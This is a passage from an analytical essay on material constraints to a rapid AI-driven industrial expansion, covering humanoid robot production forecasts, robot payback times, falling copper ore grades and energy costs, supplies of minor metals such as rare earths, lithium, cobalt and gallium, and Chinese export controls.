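Even after someone develops a good robot, producing millions would take time. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI considers a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand then becomes almost unlimited. Humanoid production would be about 200,000 a year at that point. Epoch AI uses past emergencies to estimate how much production could speed up. American fighter plane output, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the annual growth factor became about 2.2 times as large. In the most comparable cases, it became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If the humanoid trend sped up by similar factors, output would reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

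Epoch AI lowers this range after looking at the supply of parts. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A simple humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and factories make about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them go into humanoids. Robots with complex hands might need three times as many reducers. The motors also need magnet metals, whose supply is a separate problem.

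| Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 | Epoch AI's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

Market forecasts that don't assume such a sudden leap are lower. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 shipments in 2030, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts slightly more, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Epoch AI's scenario assumes that human engineers and workers run the expansion, so capable AI might speed it up. But the scenario also assumes that the robot works, which is the point in dispute. Epoch AI estimates how fast companies could copy a good humanoid, but doesn't estimate when they will have one.

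### Payback and service life

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. A robot that worked at a person's speed for all 8,760 hours in a year would do $262,800 worth of work. Dividing the robot's price by that amount gives 0.11 years.

If the robot works at half human speed and for half the hours, it does a quarter as much work, and the payback time rises to about 24 weeks. Half speed is not an especially pessimistic assumption. An unconfirmed account in Moneyoval's *Tesla Halts Optimus Robot Production Amid Technical Setbacks* put Optimus at less than half a human's efficiency when moving batteries, and the woman with numb fingertips worked at a quarter of her normal speed.

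| Robot | Value of work per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, human speed, every hour | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000, half speed, half the hours | $65,700 | 24 weeks |
| $95,000, half speed, half the hours | $65,700 | 75 weeks |

These figures leave out electricity, computing and repairs. Repairs could matter most if the report about Tesla's hands is right. Replacing two hands at $6,000 each would cost $12,000 every six weeks. The robot in the first row would do about $30,000 worth of work in that time, easily enough to cover the hands. The robot in the second row would do only about $7,600 worth, so it would never pay for itself. If its hands lasted twice as long because it works half as many hours as the first, it would pay for itself in a little over two years. A company in that position would do better to fit simple grippers and give the robot easier tasks.

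A short service life would also slow growth, but only to a limited extent in an economy that is already growing fast. Suppose the number of robots has to double every year. If robots lasted forever, a fleet of one million would need another million by the end of the year. If each lasted exactly a year, all of the original million would wear out, and factories would have to make two million. So a one-year life at most doubles the number of robots factories must build.

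In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot making takes up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and equipment in general loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year. Doubling the robot share would keep it below 3 per cent. Robots and computing together lower Binder's growth rate by only 0.06 a year, so replacing robots every year should lower it by less than a further 0.06, which would add less than a month to the doubling time.

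The effect is much larger when growth is slow. To keep a fleet at a constant size, factories would have to replace every robot each year instead of 10 to 20 per cent of them, which means making five to ten times as many. The number of robots at work could never exceed one year's production. If factories were making 5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, at most 5 million would be working.

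Several moderate shortcomings could also combine. A robot that does a quarter of the expected work, costs three times as much and lasts only a year would make robot labour about 20 times as expensive as Binder assumes, well beyond the tenfold rise in robot and computing costs that he tested. Mass production would probably lower its price, and better control software could make it faster, but engineers would still have to develop a longer-lasting body and hands.

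## Falling ore grades as output multiplies

A mining company can buy more trucks and mills, but it can't duplicate its deposit. Companies usually mine the richest and most accessible ore first, so later mines get lower-grade ore. Ore grade is the share of mined rock, by mass, that is the wanted metal. Whether known designs stay usable as output multiplies depends partly on how far grades would fall and what it would cost to mine the poorer ore.

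Copper is the hardest case among the metals industry uses in bulk. Motors, transformers and cables need it, and a typical copper mine already digs ore that is more than 99 per cent waste.

### From rock to metal

Most copper comes from sulphide ores, which contain copper combined with sulphur. Miners blast and dig the rock, crush it, and grind it to a powder fine enough to free the copper minerals. In a process called flotation, they mix the powder with water and chemicals that make those minerals cling to air bubbles, then skim off the bubbles. This leaves most of the waste behind and produces a concentrate that is roughly 25 to 35 per cent copper. A smelter melts the concentrate into metal about 99 per cent pure, and electrical refining removes most of the remaining impurities.

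Producing a tonne of copper takes at least 200 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.5 per cent, and at least 400 tonnes at 0.25 per cent. At the lower grade, the mine needs about twice as many trucks and mills and twice as much energy for the same output, so the cost of mining and grinding per tonne of copper is roughly inversely proportional to the ore grade. The smelter receives the same concentrate in both cases, so its costs don't depend on the grade.

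The table gives estimates, in megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of copper, based on operating data from eight mines of the American company Freeport-McMoRan. *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) collected these estimates with other earlier results. For grinding, the table uses the middle of the range.

| Stage | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
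| Mining and crushing | 7.2 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| Grinding | 8.5 | 16.5 | 33.1 |
| Flotation and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Total | 34.9 | 53.3 | 89.4 |

The first three rows double so exactly that the estimates probably assume the 1/G rule, so they illustrate it but don't test it.

The rule also leaves out the waste rock that miners have to remove to reach the ore. According to *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, open-pit mines moved 1.1 tonnes of waste per tonne of ore in 1930 and 2.5 tonnes in 2010, while the average grade fell from 1.7 to 0.7 per cent. For each tonne of copper, they therefore needed 2.4 times as much ore but had to move about four times as much rock in total. Pits also get deeper, and Koppelaar and Koppelaar find that each extra 100 metres adds about 7 per cent to a mine's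 electricity use.

### How steeply energy use rises

Researchers often use a power law in which energy per tonne is proportional to G^(−n), where G is the ore grade. Halving the grade then multiplies energy by 2^n. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, found n = 0.60 across 34 metals. On that estimate, halving the grade raises energy use by about half. The total in the table rises by nearly the same amount between 1 and 0.5 per cent ore, because smelting is still a large part of it. Between 0.5 and 0.25 per cent, the total rises by 68 per cent. As grades fall further, mining and grinding use most of the energy and n approaches 1, so an exponent of 0.60 would understate the energy needed for very poor ore.

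Koppelaar and Koppelaar studied only the steps before smelting, using 191 records from 28 copper operations, and found a much steeper rise in energy use. For surface mines 300 metres deep, their formula gives 52 MJ per kilogram at a grade of 0.5 per cent, 95 at 0.4 and 255 at 0.3. That is an almost fivefold increase, whereas the 1/G rule predicts an increase of two-thirds over the same range. One reason may be that poorer ores often need finer grinding.

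Binder cites this study for an exponent above 1, but it doesn't support any single exponent. A supplement, *Ore grade and depth impacts on copper energy inputs*, reports that a plain power law fitted the mines with flotation plants badly. The researchers preferred a formula in which the logarithm of energy rises with 1/G, where G is the ore grade. That formula behaves like a power law with an exponent n of about 1.2 near a grade of 1 per cent and about 4 near 0.3 per cent.

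This can't continue for long. At 0.15 per cent, the formula gives more than 13,000 MJ per kilogram, about 260 times its value at 0.5 per cent. The poorest ores in the flotation data behind the formula were close to 0.5 per cent, so even the figure for 0.3 per cent is an extrapolation. The International Copper Association reports that the Highland Valley mine in Canada was processing 0.30 per cent ore in 2012, down from 0.47 per cent in 1988. Known designs can therefore work at 0.3 per cent, at least at a favourable site.

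Binder uses n = 1, which lies between the two studies. Data from working mines suggest this is reasonable for energy. In *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining*, Calvo, Mudd and colleagues (2016) found that average copper grades fell by about 25 per cent in ten years while energy use rose by 46 per cent. Binder repeats both figures, but the 46 per cent is a rise in total energy use, and production rose by 30 per cent over the same period. If production means metal, energy per tonne rose by about 12 per cent, whereas the 1/G rule predicts 33 per cent. Binder also attributes the result to Chile. Calvo and colleagues report it for copper mines in general, although 14 of the mines they sampled were Chilean.

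The *Productivity Report of Large Copper* (2023), by Chile's national productivity commission (CNEP), shows a larger increase. From 2000 to 2014, Chile's copper output rose by 19 per cent, energy use by 79 per cent and capital by 178 per cent. Energy per tonne therefore rose by half, close to what the rule predicts, since falling grades meant handling about 40 per cent more material. But capital per tonne more than doubled. CNEP mainly blames a boom in copper prices, during which companies pursued output at the expense of efficiency. An industrial explosion would be a far bigger rush to expand, so equipment costs could rise by more than falling grades alone would cause, unless AI managed the expansion better than people did.

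### Copper at two, five and ten times today's economy

To estimate how far grades would fall, Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy twice as large would then need another 800 million tonnes. He estimates the grade of the poorest ore that miners would have to use at each size of economy, then divides today's grade of 0.5 per cent by that grade to find how many times as much mining equipment each tonne of copper would need. The table adds the totals that follow from his assumption.

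| Size of economy | Copper mined since the start of mining (million tonnes) | Still to be mined (million tonnes) | Poorest grade needed | Equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | – | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 800 | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | 80,000 | 79,200 | No estimate | No estimate |

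The starting grade is uncertain. Calvo and colleagues give a world average of 0.62 per cent, which would raise the three multipliers to about 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1. But Binder compares today's average ore with the poorest ore of the future, which overstates the average increase.

The total supply of copper is a bigger problem. Binder's assumption implies that an economy ten times today's size would require extracting 8 billion tonnes, though he writes only that the amount would exceed 5 billion. He cites an estimate of 5 to 6 billion tonnes for all usable deposits, including undiscovered ones. Even if miners recovered every tonne, copper would run out when the economy was about seven to eight and a half times its present size, after roughly three doublings. An economy 100 times today's size would need at least 13 times as much copper as the deposits contain.

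Binder's assumption may overstate the need for copper. If a third of the copper mined so far has ended up in landfill, a tenfold economy would need only about 4.8 billion more tonnes, just within the estimate. A hundredfold economy would still need far more than the estimate.

Reserves, the copper that companies have surveyed and can mine profitably today, are much smaller, at 980 million tonnes. The first doubling would use more than four-fifths of them. But exploration and higher prices add to reserves. Calvo and colleagues used a figure of 720 million tonnes in 2016, and reserves have grown since then despite about a decade of mining.

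### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that copper occurs in two forms. A small share is in distinct mineral grains, in rock that contains at least about 0.1 per cent copper. Nearly all the rest is in ordinary rock, at an average of about 0.006 per cent, where single copper atoms replace other atoms inside common minerals. Skinner expected to find little copper at concentrations between these two.

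Grinding can free mineral grains but not single atoms, so to get copper out of ordinary rock, a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. This jump in energy use is the mineralogical barrier. Skinner's argument also applies to other scarce metals, including nickel and zinc.

The chemical difference is less controversial than the gap between the groups. Mining companies have little reason to measure rock that is too poor to sell, so geologists have few data on the grades where the gap should be. If the amount of copper changes smoothly with grade, there may be a great deal of it just below 0.1 per cent. Calvo and colleagues cite studies of uranium, nickel and zinc in which deposit size rose faster than grade fell, so poorer deposits contained more metal. That is encouraging, but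 the studies cover deposits that companies already consider ore, so they can't show how much metal there is in poorer rock.

For copper, known designs may reach their limit before this dispute matters. Binder estimates that grinding and flotation are practical only for ore grades above about 0.2 per cent, but his tenfold economy needs ore of 0.15 per cent. He accepts that his extrapolation probably fails at that grade. So even if Skinner was wrong, miners would need a different process or manufacturers would need a different metal once output reached somewhere between five and ten times today's level.

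### Iron, aluminium and nickel

Iron, the main ingredient of steel, is much less of a problem. The poorest ores in use require handling only about twice as much rock per tonne of iron as the best. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of iron. Known resources exceed 800 billion tonnes of ore, enough for 32 years at ten times today's rate of mining.

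At a hundred times today's rate, they would last only about three years. Binder considers iron unconstrained at any plausible scale, but his estimates stop at ten times today's rate. Beyond that, the argument is that iron is common throughout the crust, with no known barrier, so costs should rise gradually as ores get poorer.

Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the crust. Known resources of bauxite, its usual ore, would last 12 to 17 years at ten times today's mining rate and little more than a year at a hundred times. Clays and other rocks also contain enormous amounts of aluminium, but extracting it would mostly require scaling up known processes. While bauxite lasts, electricity is the main constraint, because smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

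Nickel is more like copper. Binder estimates that equipment per tonne would rise 1.5-fold in an economy twice today's size, 2.5-fold at five times and fourfold at ten times. Only 1.7 per cent of known nickel is in the richest tenth of its ores, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for iron and zinc, so miners have little rich ore to use first. But a known substitute for the traditional ore can become dominant. Indonesia now produces about 60 per cent of the world's nickel from laterites, weathered surface ores that need different processing from the traditional sulphide ores.

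### Would poorer ore slow growth?

In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argued that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth. His calculations support this on cost, because metal mines are a small part of the economy. His central growth rate, before allowing for construction lags, is 0.788 a year. It would fall to 0.780 if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much equipment, and to 0.751 if they needed twenty times as much. These results imply that those mines hold only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the capital in his fastest-growing economy, and that all metal mines hold a little over 1 per cent. Binder puts mining as a whole at roughly 4 per cent of the supply chain for investment, but even at that share, tripling its equipment would add only 8 per cent to the capital the economy needs.

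Fizaine and Court reached a similar conclusion about the energy that solar, wind and nuclear plants return. They found that depleting any one metal made no significant difference unless its grade became very low. But the difference could be large if the grades of all metals fell together, as they would in an economy that was multiplying everything at once.

Past prices also suggest that mining poorer ore need not make metal expensive. Average copper grades fell from about 2 to 0.8 per cent over the twentieth century. Koppelaar and Koppelaar give the copper price in 2013 dollars as about $8,000 a tonne in 1900, $4,000 in the 1940s, $6,800 in the mid-1970s and $2,350 in 1999. It reached $9,270 in 2011 and had fallen to about $6,000 by 2015, so there is no clear upward trend.

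But mining technology improved throughout that period. Koppelaar and Koppelaar credit flotation, larger mines and later leaching with keeping costs down. Grades also fell partly because better methods made poor ore worth mining. Steady prices are therefore good evidence that the industry can adapt to lower grades over a century, but weak evidence that it could do so in a few years with fixed designs.

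### Finding and opening mines

A new mine usually takes much longer to develop than a new factory. Green's *Three Non-Economic Challenges Facing the Renewable-Energy Transition* cites International Energy Agency figures of 13 to 18 years for a nickel mine and 6 to 9 for a lithium mine. For mines in general, exploration and feasibility studies typically take more than ten years, planning and permits add almost two, and construction adds two and a half.

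An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 30,000-fold in 15 years, so mines that took 15 years to open would come far too late. The early doublings would have to rely on deposits that geologists have already found. Known copper deposits contain about 2.1 billion tonnes, enough for an economy 3.6 times its present size, or a little under two doublings. Opening mines at these deposits would still take about three years, so companies would have to start enough mines to supply the economy of three years later, as with chip factories.

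Mining would also have to grow much more than the economy as a whole. According to the Chilean industry association Consejo Minero (2026), mines produced 22.9 million tonnes of copper in 2024, less than 3 per cent of the 800 million tonnes that Binder assumes are already in use. Doubling that stock in one year would take 35 times the present output. If the first doubling took 4.3 years, as in Binder's transition estimate for the United States, mines would need to average about eight times today's output. The real increase could be smaller, because much of this copper is in houses and consumer goods, which an expanding industry would not have to duplicate at first. But it would still be many times larger than any increase copper mining has achieved in a few years.

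Recycling would help little. It supplied 10.7 million tonnes of copper in 2024, almost a third of all production, but it only reuses copper already mined. When the stock doubles every year, nearly all the new metal has to come from mines.

Miners would need undiscovered deposits before the second doubling was complete. The newsletter essay *What the Machine Eats* reports an S&P Global count of 239 major copper discoveries since 1990, only 14 of them in the latest decade. Those 14 hold 3.5 per cent of the copper found over the whole period. The decline may partly reflect how much companies chose to spend on exploration and where they looked, so it doesn't prove that little copper remains to be found.

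AI could shorten the search by analysing geological data and directing robots that drill day and night. Faster permits would save more time. But geologists often need the results of one round of drilling to decide where to drill next, so adding drills would not shorten exploration in proportion.

Local conditions can also limit a mine that has plenty of ore. Chile produces about a quarter of the world's copper, and Ramirez and Holden (2026) report that water scarcity now limits production there. Companies can pipe in desalinated seawater, which is a known design, but the plants and pumps add to the equipment and energy a mine needs.

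### Which remedies are known designs?

The available remedies differ in how much new technology they need.

| Remedy | Novelty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grinding poorer ore, down to about 0.2% copper | Copy, with more equipment per tonne | Such ore may run out between five and ten times today's output |
| Leaching | Copy for suitable ores, scale-up for others | Ore chemistry |
| Aluminium wire | Known substitute | Electricity, and larger motors |
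| Seabed nodules | Scale-up | Little copper compared with the need |
| Copper from common rock | Invention | Energy, and no working process |

Leaching is a known design that avoids fine grinding and smelting. Miners pile up crushed ore and trickle acid through it to dissolve the copper, then recover the metal with solvents and electricity. This process supplied 4.8 million tonnes in 2024, about a fifth of mined copper. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant link between grade and energy use at mines that only leach, but their figures exclude the energy needed to make the acid and other chemicals. An earlier study they cite included that energy and found that energy use rose steeply as grades fell. Existing leaching methods work best on oxide ores and some low-grade sulphide ores, so they can't replace flotation everywhere.

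Aluminium is the most useful of these remedies. Replacing a tonne of copper wire takes about half a tonne of aluminium, so replacing all the copper now mined each year would take about 11.5 million tonnes, roughly a sixth of current annual aluminium output. Smelting that half-tonne uses about 27 gigajoules of electricity, while producing a tonne of copper from 0.5 per cent ore uses 53 gigajoules of energy. The aluminium figure excludes mining and refining bauxite, but the switch is unlikely to require much extra energy. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which most industrial users could accept.

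If aluminium replaced three-quarters of the copper in new products, each further copy of today's economy would need 200 million tonnes of copper instead of 800 million. Using only known designs, the economy could then grow to 26 to 31 times its present size before exhausting deposits of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which is almost five doublings instead of three. An economy 100 times today's size would still need about 20 billion tonnes.

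Seabed nodules are metal-rich lumps that lie on the ocean floor at depths of four to six kilometres. Vehicles could suck them up and pump them to a ship, but as of 2025 nobody was mining them commercially. Binder blames unfinished international rules more than technology, though getting such machines to run reliably at high volume is still scale-up work. The richest area, in the Pacific, contains about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and some cobalt, but only about 230 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of what one copy of today's economy would need.

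Extracting copper from common rock would require invention, but the economy might be able to supply the equipment and keep growing. If the pattern in Binder's growth rates continued, a hundredfold rise in the equipment needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower growth from 0.788 to about 0.63 a year. A thousandfold rise would lower it to about 0.22, a doubling time of just over three years. Energy would be a tighter limit. On Koppelaar and Koppelaar's estimate, copper production uses about 0.15 per cent of the world's energy. Even at today's output, a hundredfold increase in energy per tonne would raise that to 15 per cent, and a thousandfold increase would take more energy than the world now uses. No mine extracts copper this way, so nobody can yet use a working plant to estimate the equipment and energy required.

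## Minor metals for robots, motors and chips at tenfold and hundredfold demand

Robots, motors and chips also contain metals that industry uses in far smaller amounts than copper, such as neodymium in magnets, lithium in batteries and gallium in some chips. A shortage of one of these metals, like a shortage of a special bearing, may delay every machine that needs it, even if the metal costs little.

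A metal could run short because there is too little in the ground, because refineries are slow to expand, or because a government bans its export. Only too little metal in the ground would force industry to change its designs permanently. Industry could overcome the other two problems by copying existing refineries, though that takes time.

### Metals that depend on other metals

Companies obtain many minor metals mainly as by-products of mining something else. IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026) attributes 78 per cent of the world's cobalt to copper mines and 22 per cent to nickel mines. Only about 1 per cent comes from mines operated mainly for cobalt. A copper company earns more when cobalt becomes expensive, but rarely opens a new mine for the cobalt alone.

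If every industry grew equally, the supply of by-product metals would roughly keep up with demand, because ten times as much copper mining would also yield about ten times as much cobalt. But machinery would make up a much larger share of an industrial explosion than of today's economy, so demand for some of the metals it uses would grow faster than demand for other metals. Substitution can also reduce the supply of a by-product. If aluminium replaced most copper wire, companies would mine less copper and so produce less cobalt. They could produce more gallium, though, because most gallium comes from bauxite, the ore of aluminium.

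Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium* that bauxite contains an average of 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Companies mine roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which would contain about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, but they recovered only about 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025. If enough refineries installed recovery equipment, they could supply ten times as much gallium from the same bauxite. A hundredfold increase would require at least four times as much bauxite.

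Germanium comes mostly from the residues of zinc processing. S&P Global's *Market Report Germanium* (2026) explains that zinc companies have little reason to invest in recovering it, because they earn much more from the zinc. Much of the germanium goes to waste, even though a design for recovering it already exists.

Rare earths have a different problem, which is that these 17 chemically similar metals occur together, so miners can't dig up only the ones they want. A common type of ore yields about half cerium, a third lanthanum, and a sixth neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* gives 2025 prices per kilogram of $1.00 for lanthanum oxide, $1.71 for cerium oxide and $69 for mixed neodymium and praseodymium oxide. At those prices, neodymium and praseodymium provide about 90 per cent of the value. Producing more neodymium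 also means handling a lot of cerium and lanthanum that few people want, which raises costs but need not stop production.

Separating rare earths takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps, and few companies outside China have much experience doing it at scale. The refining of other minor metals is similarly concentrated. Electric Energy Online (2026) cites a finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Its share of gallium refining is 99 per cent.

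### How long reserves would last

The table divides reserves by yearly output, using the US Geological Survey's figures and treating output as a measure of demand.

| Metal | Main use | Output in 2025 (tonnes) | Reserves (tonnes) | Years at today's output | Years at 10 times | Years at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths (as oxides) | Magnets | 390,000 | Over 75 million | 192 | 19 | 1.9 |
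| Lithium | Batteries | 290,000 | 37 million | 128 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Cobalt | Batteries | 310,000 | 12 million | 39 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Gallium | Radio and power chips, LEDs | 900 | No figure | – | – | – |
| Germanium | Fibre optics, infrared lenses | No reliable figure | No figure | – | – | – |
| Tantalum | Electronic capacitors | 2,500 | At least 400,000 | 160 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Gold | Jewellery | 3,300 | 66,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

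The rare-earth figure includes a correction in USGS's *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), which cut Brazil's reserves from 21 to 11 million tonnes. For comparison, copper reserves would last about 43 years at today's output. Rare earths, lithium and tantalum are therefore more plentiful than copper relative to industrial use, and geology alone gives little reason to expect them to run out first.

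If output doubled every year, cobalt reserves would last just under five years, and output by then would be about 28 times today's. Rare-earth reserves would last about seven years, when output would be about 130 times today's. Exploration would probably add to the reserves of both.

How fast output could rise is a more pressing question. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), lithium production outside the United States rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994 to 290,000 in 2025, doubling about every five and a half years. Rare-earth production doubled about every 12 years over the same period. These rates depended on demand as well as on what producers could do, so they aren't limits. Lithium output grew by 31 per cent in 2025 alone, which would double it in about two and a half years if it continued. USGS has projected that lithium and cobalt capacity will double over five years, while gallium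 capacity will stay about the same.

### Magnets for a billion robots

An electric humanoid has a motor in almost every joint. To keep the motors small, makers use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest sold in volume. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium stops the magnets from weakening when they get hot. Terbium works better, but its oxide costs about four times as much.

Most analysts estimate that a humanoid robot contains two to four kilograms of these magnets, though designs still change too often for a firm figure. About 30 per cent of a magnet's weight is neodymium and praseodymium, which magnet makers usually buy as a mixture, so a robot with three kilograms of magnets needs about 0.9 kilograms of the mixture. If the magnets also contain 2 per cent dysprosium, the robot needs 60 grams of that.

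The US Geological Survey doesn't break down world rare-earth output by metal. If a fifth of all rare-earth oxide is neodymium and praseodymium, and 0.6 per cent is dysprosium, yearly output is equivalent to about 67,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium combined and 2,000 tonnes of dysprosium.

| Metal | One robot | 100 million robots | One billion robots | Estimated yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
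| Neodymium and praseodymium | 0.9 kg | 90,000 tonnes | 900,000 tonnes | 67,000 tonnes |
| Dysprosium | 0.06 kg | 6,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |

A hundred million robots would take 16 months of the world's neodymium and praseodymium output and three years of its dysprosium. A billion would take 13 years of neodymium and praseodymium output and 30 years of dysprosium, even if none went to cars, wind turbines or other machines. These other uses are growing too. The International Energy Agency finds in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that demand for the four magnet metals has doubled since 2015. It expects demand to rise by another third by 2030, with automation and robotics adding more after that.

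Building the billion robots over five years would take almost three times today's annual output of neodymium and praseodymium each year. Mines and refineries would have to expand output almost fourfold to supply existing users as well. Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, which would use 7 to 13 per cent of today's output of neodymium and praseodymium and 15 to 30 per cent of that of dysprosium.

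There is enough neodymium in the ground for a billion robots. They would use about 7 per cent of the neodymium and praseodymium in reserves, if reserves contain the same mix of metals as today's output. We can be less sure that there is enough dysprosium. It belongs to a less abundant group of rare earths, though some ores, including certain clays, contain more of them (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). Burma mined about 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, but nobody has published reliable figures for the country's reserves.

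Higher rare-earth prices wouldn't hurt robot makers much. At 2025 prices, the rare-earth oxides needed for one robot cost about $90. If the oxides became ten times as expensive, a $30,000 robot would cost about 3 per cent more. Robot makers could therefore outbid most other buyers and pay for new mines, but they would still have to wait for the mines to open. Recycling could later supply much of the metal for replacement robots, since worn-out machines still contain their magnets, but recyclers recover only small amounts today.

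### Lithium and cobalt

Humanoids need much less lithium than cars do. A typical humanoid battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, while an electric car's might store 60. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, estimates that the world consumed 263,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025 and that 88 per cent went into batteries. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) puts battery demand that year at a little over 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours. That is about 150 grams of lithium per kilowatt-hour, or 300 grams per robot. A billion robots would need 300,000 tonnes, about one year's output.

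Cars and electricity storage could use far more lithium, but known resources are about four times as large as reserves. At 150 million tonnes, these resources would last about 50 years at ten times today's output and five years at a hundred times. Some of the lithium is in clays that companies are still learning to process commercially, so using all of it would require scaling up that processing.

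Cobalt is scarcer. Identified resources on land are about 25 million tonnes, enough for eight years at ten times today's output. The seabed contains much more, but estimates vary widely. *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) estimates 5 billion tonnes in seabed nodules, while IISD's total for all resources implies only about 300 million tonnes on the seabed. Even the lower figure is 12 times the amount on land, but companies would have to make seabed mining work to use it.

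Manufacturers, especially in China, already make enormous numbers of battery cells with a lithium iron phosphate electrode, which contain neither cobalt nor nickel. These cells store perhaps a fifth to a third less energy per kilogram, so a robot would have to carry a heavier battery or recharge more often. Jet engines and the hard alloys in cutting tools also contain cobalt. Ceramics and nickel alloys can replace it in some of these uses, but Ewing warns that they may perform worse or cost more.

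Sodium-ion batteries would remove the need for lithium as well. Companies have begun to sell them, but far fewer than lithium batteries, so they are near the end of scale-up. They generally store less energy for their weight, which matters less for grid storage than for robots.

Refining cobalt, a by-product, can also depend on another by-product, sulphur. Indonesian plants use large amounts of sulphur to make the sulphuric acid that extracts nickel and cobalt from their ore. The Cobalt Institute's *Quarterly Cobalt Market Update Overview 2026 2Q* (2026) cuts the forecast of Indonesian cobalt output for the year by 9 per cent and shows production costs about twice as high as in 2025, mostly because of sulphur. Most sulphur comes from refining oil and gas. An economy that stopped using fossil fuels would have to get it elsewhere, for example by mining it or recovering it from metal ores, as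 companies already do on a smaller scale.

### Gallium, germanium, tantalum and gold

The processors that run AI are mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would not stop their production. Gallium matters more for radio equipment, LEDs, lasers and compact power supplies. Silicon can replace it in many power supplies and some radio circuits, but the device usually wastes more electricity or is bulkier. Schnebele reports that gallium has no effective substitute in many military uses.

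Gallium output could also grow quickly at first, because existing plants could make about 1,700 tonnes a year, nearly twice what they made in 2025. At $580 a kilogram, the price American importers paid, a year's world output is worth only about $520 million. An economy able to build thousands of factories could easily afford recovery equipment.

Germanium is harder to assess because there is too little reliable information to estimate world production or reserves (Tolcin 2026, *Germanium*), so nobody can calculate how long supplies would last at tenfold demand. Known substitutes cover some important uses. For example, infrared lenses can use a special glass, and manufacturers already sell optical fibres with pure silica cores instead of silica mixed with germanium.

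Tantalum goes into small, reliable capacitors, which smooth the flow of electricity in a circuit. The table's reserve figure covers only Australia, Brazil, China and Russia. Congo and Rwanda produced about two-thirds of world output in 2025 but have no published reserve figures (Friedline 2026, *Tantalum*), so the real total may be much larger. Supply is fragile, however. *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* reports that European prices had risen 90 per cent since the start of the year after a landslide at a Congolese mine, with AI data centres also expected to buy more capacitors. Ceramic and aluminium capacitors can replace tantalum ones for many purposes, but they may take up more space or be less stable.

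Electronics account for only 7 per cent of the use of gold, which looks like the scarcest metal in the table, according to Sheaffer (2026), in *Gold*. That share of mine output is about 230 tonnes a year. At ten times that rate, electronics would still need less gold than mines now produce, and the US Treasury's 8,130 tonnes alone could supply them for three and a half years. At a hundred times, they would need 23,000 tonnes a year, and mineable reserves would last less than three years. Manufacturers would then have to melt down bars and jewellery or use other metals, as they already do in many chip packages, where copper wires have replaced gold.

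### Export controls

Gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the *Executive summary* of the IEA's 2026 outlook. The gap comes mainly from Chinese export restrictions. If deposits were running out, these metals would be expensive in China too.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it tightened controls on seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The rules also covered alloys, so many neodymium magnets needed an export licence. China added further controls in October but suspended them a month later, until November 2026. It also suspended the ban on gallium exports to the United States. The April controls stayed in force, although China began giving general licences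 to selected exporters.

Shortages appeared within weeks. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that the magnet restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May. Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025* quotes the IEA's finding that some carmakers had to cut or suspend production. The IEA also estimates that wider Chinese controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That is thousands of times the value of the gallium market.

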